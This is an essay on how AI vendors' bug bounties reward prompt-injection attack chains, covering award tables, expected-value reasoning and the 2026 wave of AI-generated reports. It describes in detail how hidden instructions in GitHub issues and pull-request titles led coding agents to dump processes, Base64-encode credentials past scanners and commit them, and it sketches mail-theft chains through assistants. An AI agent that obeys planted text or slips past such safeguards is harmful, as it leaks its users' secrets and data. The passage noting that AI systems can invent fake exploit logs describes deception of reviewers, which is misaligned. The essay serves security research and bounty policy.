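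Security companies have another reason to publish, because a dispute with Google or Microsoft can attract customers. FireTail's case received wide press coverage, though Google paid nothing for it. An independent researcher with the same finding might have moved on to another target. Journalists are also more likely to be interested in attacks that are easy to explain, such as an invisible message in a calendar, than in a flaw in how a sandbox handles access keys.

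In the first year of Google's AI bounties, well over 100 of the reports it received led to no change. Some of those were presumably duplicates or jailbreaks, but nobody outside Google can tell how many showed no victim, how many showed a harm that Google did not count, and how many its staff misunderstood. For outsiders to know this, companies would have to publish how many AI reports they close for each reason and how many they later reopen.

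## What each further link earns, and how that changes research

A rejected report earns nothing, however much work went into it. So before extending an attack, a researcher has to estimate how much the next step would add to the award and how likely it is to succeed.

The table below lists the reward for each of the six stages of the mailbox example. It treats the assistant as a flagship product at Google, the consumer version of Copilot at Microsoft, and an agent covered by OpenAI's safety bounty. It also assumes a complete report and, for OpenAI, an attack that works at least half the time. The dollar amounts come from the companies' rules or press reports of them. Italicized entries also depend on an inference about how staff would classify the stage.

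| Stage | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Misbehaviour in the user's own session | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| B: False summary | *$0* | $0 | *$0* | *$0* |
| C: Lasting false memory | Up to $5,000 | *$0 or $8,000* | *$0, or up to $7,500* | *Unclear* |
| D: Mail stolen after one click | Up to $15,000 | $4,000 or $6,000 | Up to $7,500 | *Possibly eligible, amount unpublished* |
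| E: Mail stolen with no click | Up to $15,000 | $8,000 or $12,000 | Up to $7,500 | *Probably eligible, amount unpublished* |
| F: Forwarding rule added | Up to $20,000 | *$8,000 or $12,000* | Up to $7,500 | *Probably eligible, amount unpublished* |

Microsoft's reward for stolen mail depends on whether staff label the flaw Inference Manipulation or Information Disclosure. OpenAI could pay more than $7,500 if it moved the report to its security program.

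The best next step for a researcher with a working one-click theft depends on the company. Removing the click doubles the award at Microsoft but doesn't raise the maximum at Google, where finding a tool that changes the victim's account could add $5,000. At OpenAI, it is often best to make the attack more reliable, because an attack that works 40% of the time earns nothing, while one that works 50% of the time can earn up to $7,500.

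Most reports earn much less than the maximum. Google's first-year AI rewards averaged roughly $2,100 per report that led to a product change.

### How much work the next link justifies

A researcher should spend no more on another link than its chance of success multiplied by the increase in the award. Suppose someone can make Copilot give a false summary, which earns nothing, and estimates a 30% chance of turning it into a one-click theft worth $4,000. The attempt is worth up to 0.3 × $4,000, or $1,200, which covers 24 hours of work at $50 an hour. The $4,000 is Microsoft's award, and the other figures are illustrative.

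The expected reward falls quickly if the attack needs more than one new link. If two links are missing and the researcher has an independent 30% chance of finding each, the chance of completing the theft is 9%. The company pays nothing for finding only one, so the expected reward for the whole attempt is $360, enough to justify about seven hours of work.

By this measure, bounties alone would not pay for much of the best-known research. Aim's three months of work on EchoLeak would be about 500 hours for one person working full time, or $25,000 at the same rate. Microsoft pays at most $12,000 for a zero-click theft from consumer Copilot, which would cover 240 hours even if success were certain.

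The calculation changes when the researcher already has a flaw that would earn an award. Suppose the one-click theft works, and there is a 30% chance of removing the click and raising the award from $4,000 to $8,000. The attempt is again worth $1,200, but if the researcher delays the report to make it, someone else may report the flaw first. The expected award from waiting is $5,200 multiplied by the chance that nobody does. If the risk that somebody does is above about 23%, waiting is worth less than reporting now, even if the extra work costs nothing.

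The researcher can reduce this risk by reporting the one-click theft immediately and sending the improved version later, since both Google and Microsoft may reconsider an award. A researcher who has only produced a false summary has less reason to report early, because it earns no award. The rules therefore encourage researchers to withhold incomplete attacks and report complete ones quickly.

### Why exits and tools are worth more than new injections

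A researcher needs only one working injection, because a second wording that works equally well adds nothing to the award. A second way to get data out may be a separate bug with its own award, and so may a tool that changes the account without the user's approval. A new way to get data out is also less likely than a reworded injection to duplicate someone else's report.

Exits and tools are also easier to test, because the researcher doesn't first have to get the model to follow instructions in a stranger's email. Once an exit works, an old injection may be enough to complete the attack.

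This reasoning holds only while working injections are easy to find. If most injections fail as often as they did in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 tests, the injection could be the hardest link to find. A researcher who already knew of an open exit would then have good reason to spend weeks looking for a working injection, though the company would still pay only for the complete attack.

### Comment and Control

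Aonan Guan, a security engineer, tried one method against coding agents from three companies and received three very different awards. He worked on the method with researchers from Johns Hopkins University and called it "Comment and Control", a play on the "command and control" servers that attackers use to direct malware.

The agents run as automated jobs in GitHub Actions. Each agent reads text that outsiders can write, such as the title of a pull request (a proposed change to the code), and runs alongside secrets such as access keys. The attacker writes instructions on GitHub and the agent follows them. The stolen keys then appear in a comment, log or file on GitHub, so the attacker doesn't need a server.

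The awards below come from Guan's own account in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* gives the same amounts.

| Agent | What the attack needed | The company's response | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | A malicious pull request title | Rated it Critical, at 9.4 out of 10 | $100 |
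| Google's Gemini CLI Action | A malicious issue title and several comments | Accepted the report | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden instructions, a victim who assigned the issue to Copilot, and ways past three safeguards | Called it a known architectural limitation | $500 |

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes Google's award as undisclosed, but Guan's account gives the figure. Microsoft owns GitHub, but GitHub has its own bounty program.

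The attack on Copilot was the most elaborate. Guan put the instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub's page does not display but the agent can read. The victim saw an innocent request and assigned it to Copilot. The attack then continued as follows:

1. Copilot listed the running processes and their settings. GitHub had removed secrets from the agent's command shell, but other processes still held them.
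2. Copilot encoded the list in Base64, so GitHub's scanner did not recognise the keys.
3. Copilot saved the list to the repository. The firewall allowed this because the data went to GitHub itself.

The file contained four credentials. GitHub first closed the report, saying that the issue was already known and that staff could not reproduce it. Guan then extracted the filtering code from Copilot's software to prove that GitHub had meant to prevent this. GitHub reopened the case and paid him $500 as a thank-you. That was less than GitHub's minimum award for a low-severity flaw, which was $617 until July 2026, as listed in The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

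These awards do not match the number of links or the severity rating. Anthropic rated the attack's severity near the maximum but paid the least. It told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", blocked one command and added a warning to its documentation. Guan published his account three weeks before Anthropic opened its paid public bounty, so the current rules did not apply. However, Anthropic now pays the same $100 for reports that lead it to document a risk.

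Google's $1,337 award matches the amount its older abuse rules set for a flaw of medium impact and medium probability. If staff had treated the attack as data exfiltration under the 2025 AI program, the maximum would have been at least $10,000. Neither account of the award identifies which rules Google applied.

Guan's work fits the prediction that researchers will concentrate on the tools an agent can use and the ways data can leave it. Anthropic's software inserted the pull request title straight into the prompt, so getting text to the model took little effort. Most of his account is about which commands the agents could run, where the secrets were and how to get them out. He also reused the pattern that worked on one company's agent against two others, which takes less work than looking for new flaws from scratch.

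But the awards can't explain why he did it. They totaled $1,937, equal to about 39 hours of work at $50 an hour, and Google credited five people for its part alone. Guan may have expected more money, or he may have cared more about publishing. Security researchers also valued complete demonstrations long before any company had rules for prompt injection.

### No study isolates the effect of the rules

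No published study appears to separate the effect of an impact requirement on AI security research from other influences. Existing studies answer related questions.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) analysed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 17% made clear which AI reports they accept, 44% did not mention AI reports, and 39% rejected them or had no way to receive reports. The study does not describe how researchers respond to these policies.

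*From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) looks at why reviewers judge reports invalid, but it uses reports that HackerOne users have made public, so it omits refusals that stay private. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) is closer to the question, but it covers how much a company pays rather than what it requires as proof.

The best indirect evidence may be the survey by Akgul and colleagues, in which bug hunters rated scope above expected reward when choosing which programs to work on. This suggests that refusing to pay for injections alone could redirect research even when the awards for complete attacks are modest, although the survey was about bug bounties in general.

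Comparing reports from before and after a rule change would be difficult now. GitHub tightened its proof requirements in May 2026 and changed its awards in July, but AI tools were changing the number and quality of reports at the same time. Ng writes in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that several bounty platforms date that shift to February. Researchers who submit more complete attacks after a rule change may be responding to the rule or using better tools.

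### The flood of reports in 2026

In 2026, companies had another reason to require proof, because AI made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that did not exist.

False reports were an early problem for the open-source file transfer tool curl, whose founder, Daniel Stenberg, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. He told Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that more than 15% of submissions used to be real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% were in 2025. Reviewers therefore went from reading fewer than six false reports for each real one to reading more than 19. Stenberg also found that each report took longer to check, and that some reporters pasted his questions into an AI system and sent back the answers.

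The problem grew during the year. HackerOne received 22% more reports in the third quarter than in the second, Ng said. By November, Google was receiving 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, and the average report was three times as long, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*.

The companies' responses differed in how much they helped someone with a working exploit.

| Program | What changed | What a working exploit gains |
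|---|---|---|
| Google's open-source bounty | Stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026 | Nothing, unless another Google program accepts it |
| Apple | Capped each researcher's open reports, with a 30-day wait after reaching the limit | No automatic exemption from the cap |
| GitHub | Cut public awards and set higher ones for an invitation-only program | A higher severity rating and possible entry to the better-paid program |
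| Google's Chrome bounty | Cut the base award for memory flaws to $500 | Multipliers, and up to $250,000 for a full chain |

Google said it paused its open-source bug bounty because of automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company will give an update in the first quarter of 2027 and that its cloud bounty may still accept some reports. The Google statement quoted in TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* exempts supply chain reports and gives no end date, though the article itself describes a pause on all submissions until the end of the year.

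Apple's cap shows the danger of limiting reports without looking at them. Sims reported in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* that the Italian startup Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in three weeks. Apple's limit initially prevented Bynario from reporting one that let an attacker run commands on a Mac with full administrative control. Bynario's chief executive put the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. He had an interest in a high estimate, but the delay would be hard to defend even if the flaw were worth much less. Apple later contacted Bynario and patched the flaw. Researchers can ask Apple for a higher limit.

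Microsoft set no similar cap. It paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, compared with about $17 million to 344 the year before, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*. The average payment per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. Microsoft also widened its scope during the year, so AI tools may explain only part of the change.

#### Lower awards for single flaws, higher awards for chains

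Chrome's new awards are the clearest example of how reports that are easy to produce can change the reward for a link. Google is phasing out bonuses it introduced in 2025 for showing that a flaw allowed certain powerful steps, such as reading and writing memory at will. It kept the award of up to $250,000 for a full chain, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. That is 500 times the base award for a memory flaw. Google also asked for short reports containing little more than a test that reproduces the bug, since its own software can now explain the bug and suggest a fix.

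GitHub's change has a similar effect on researchers who qualify for its invitation-only program. GitHub (2026) set these awards:

| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Suppose a researcher sees a 30% chance of turning a medium flaw into a high one. In the public program, the attempt is worth $900 on average, which covers 18 hours of work at $50 an hour. In the invitation-only program, it is worth $3,750, which covers 75 hours. After joining, the same researcher can therefore justify working about four times as long on the same link.

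The threshold for joining is one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. A researcher who combines several minor flaws into one critical attack would meet it with a single report.

### Why proof of impact filters out cheap reports

A report with a 1% chance of earning $4,000 is worth an average of $40 to the sender. If an AI system can write such a report in a minute, sending it makes sense, even if the company's staff spend an hour on each of the 99 in 100 that turn out to be wrong.

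A proof of concept changes this because someone who has not found a flaw can't produce a working proof. In May 2026, GitHub told researchers that a report is incomplete if it argues that a flaw "could lead to" harm without showing the harm. When a proof is required, a false report fails at the first test and wastes more of the sender's time than the reviewer's. This works only if staff can run the proof themselves, since an AI system can invent a log or a description of a successful attack as easily as it can invent a flaw.

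Other filters are cruder. In October, the developers of Firedancer, software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, began requiring researchers to destroy one SOL token for each report they want considered for a bounty, Ng reported. This discourages reports that are unlikely to succeed, but a researcher who finds a real flaw also loses the token if someone else reported it first. Proving impact takes honest researchers time, but they can at least learn from a failed test before they submit.

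Some evidence suggests that reports are better when the bug has been reproduced. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of open-source bug reporting, found that reports were more often valid when people had used AI to reproduce and diagnose the problem. Maintainers also did more to validate these reports than reports in which AI had discovered the bug. This is only an association, and careful people may be more likely both to reproduce a bug and to find a real one.

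#### What happens when AI can build the chain

Requiring proof of impact also limits the number of reports, because completing an attack takes work. This effect weakens as AI does more of that work.

In the earlier example, 24 hours of work on a $4,000 link made sense only if the chance of success was at least 30%. If an AI tool cut the cost of that work from $1,200 to $100, a 2.5% chance would be enough. Researchers could try many more attacks that are unlikely to work, and companies would receive more reports of complete chains.

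These reports would be valid, since the proof would still exclude false ones, but many would be duplicates. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, complained in May of "different people finding the same things with the same tools". Staff cannot tell from a working demonstration whether other people have already reported the same attack.

AI systems still have trouble producing proof that ordinary software flaws can be exploited. *Ulysses* (2026) describes the difficulty of telling an exploitable flaw from one that only looks suspicious, and of knowing whether an attempted exploit actually triggered the flaw. Roughly half the published security advisories in its sample had no proof of exploit that others could follow.

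The second difficulty is smaller for prompt injection. An AI system can automatically check whether a code from a test mailbox has reached an outside server, then change the planted email and try again. The same test that lets a company verify a report quickly also helps an AI system search for attacks. Prompt injection chains could become easy to find sooner than some other exploits, although the AI system would still need to find a way to send the data out.

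Google has made an even stronger claim about conventional flaws. It said its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model helped find serious ones in Google's services within two hours, then produced a completely reliable exploit that let an attacker run code. The Hacker News noted that nobody had independently verified this. Google initially limited the model to governments and trusted partners, so most bounty researchers could not use it.

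*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) predicts that low-effort, unproven reports will lose value while working exploit chains remain a separate and more valuable product. Chrome's current awards fit this prediction, but it depends on chains staying difficult to build. If AI tools make a common kind of email theft routine, companies will probably pay less for it and save their largest awards for new exits for stolen data or for access to more sensitive data. Google's AI program already pays a novelty bonus, which would make that change easier.

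### Objections to the impact requirement

One objection is that useful partial findings never reach the company. Someone who can alter a summary but not steal mail may keep the method private while looking for a way to get data out, or publish it after the company turns down the report, as FireTail did with the invisible text that Google declined to fix. Users remain exposed either way. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, argues more generally that current AI bounties leave gaps in coverage.

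Paying a small amount for every partial finding would work poorly while AI can generate them almost for free. GitHub has instead replaced cash with merchandise for low-risk reports that lead to a code or documentation fix. It would be better to record partial findings without paying for them, then give the first reporter a share of the reward if somebody else completes the attack. Researchers would have a reason to report early, and useless reports would earn nothing. Staff would have to decide which partial finding a later attack relied on, so this would work best for specific flaws such as an unsafe image loader.

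A related worry is that companies will repair only the link that completed the chain, as Microsoft mostly did after EchoLeak. Comment and Control is another example. Anthropic blocked the command that Guan had used to list processes, but he pointed out that an agent could read the same secrets with a different command. Google added instructions to Gemini's prompt but removed none of its tools. SecurityWeek reported that the Claude attack still worked in principle, although Guan had not tried a full bypass after the fix.

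However, the bounty rules do not determine what engineers repair. A report of a complete attack shows them every link, so they can remove access to the secrets as well as block one command. Paying for each new bypass may even encourage a broader repair, because the company keeps paying until it makes one. That incentive disappears if staff close every later report as a duplicate of the same architectural problem.

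Since May, GitHub has generally treated prompt injection through content that a user chose to give an AI tool as the user's responsibility. It still wants reports of ways past its security controls that don't require users to trust malicious content. It is hard to say which description fits Guan's Copilot attack, because the victim chose to assign the issue but could not see the instructions hidden in it. A researcher could build every link and still fail to convince GitHub that the victim's choice was uninformed.

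The requirement also favours people who can afford to work unpaid. Someone who makes five independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, still has about a 17% chance of earning nothing. A security company can absorb that loss, but a student may not be able to. Testing a workplace assistant may also require a paid account for the imaginary victim. If that costs $100, the researcher in the earlier example can afford 22 hours of work instead of 24, but someone without the $100 cannot start.

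Companies can fix part of this cheaply by lending test accounts, as Anthropic does for accepted applicants to its jailbreak bounty. The newer limits on reports are harder on newcomers than the proof itself. HackerOne now requires researchers to verify their identity, and GitHub initially allows up to four submissions from people without a sufficient record on the platform. Four is enough for someone with a genuine attack, but leaves little room to learn which findings GitHub will accept. Google plans to help by automatically publishing reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more. Newcomers will be able to see what a successful report looks like, but not why Google rejected others.

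Finally, a researcher who earns nothing without proof may be tempted to go too far. GitHub wants to see "real exploitation and concrete security impact", while Anthropic prohibits exploitation beyond the minimum needed to prove a flaw. In an attack like Guan's, a researcher could easily test the method on a stranger's repository and expose working keys. They can avoid this by setting up a repository with worthless secrets, just as they can put an invented message in a test mailbox.

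Testing with worthless secrets doesn't reveal how much access a real key would give. If the company's staff check that themselves and base the award on what they find, the researcher has no financial reason to use a real key.
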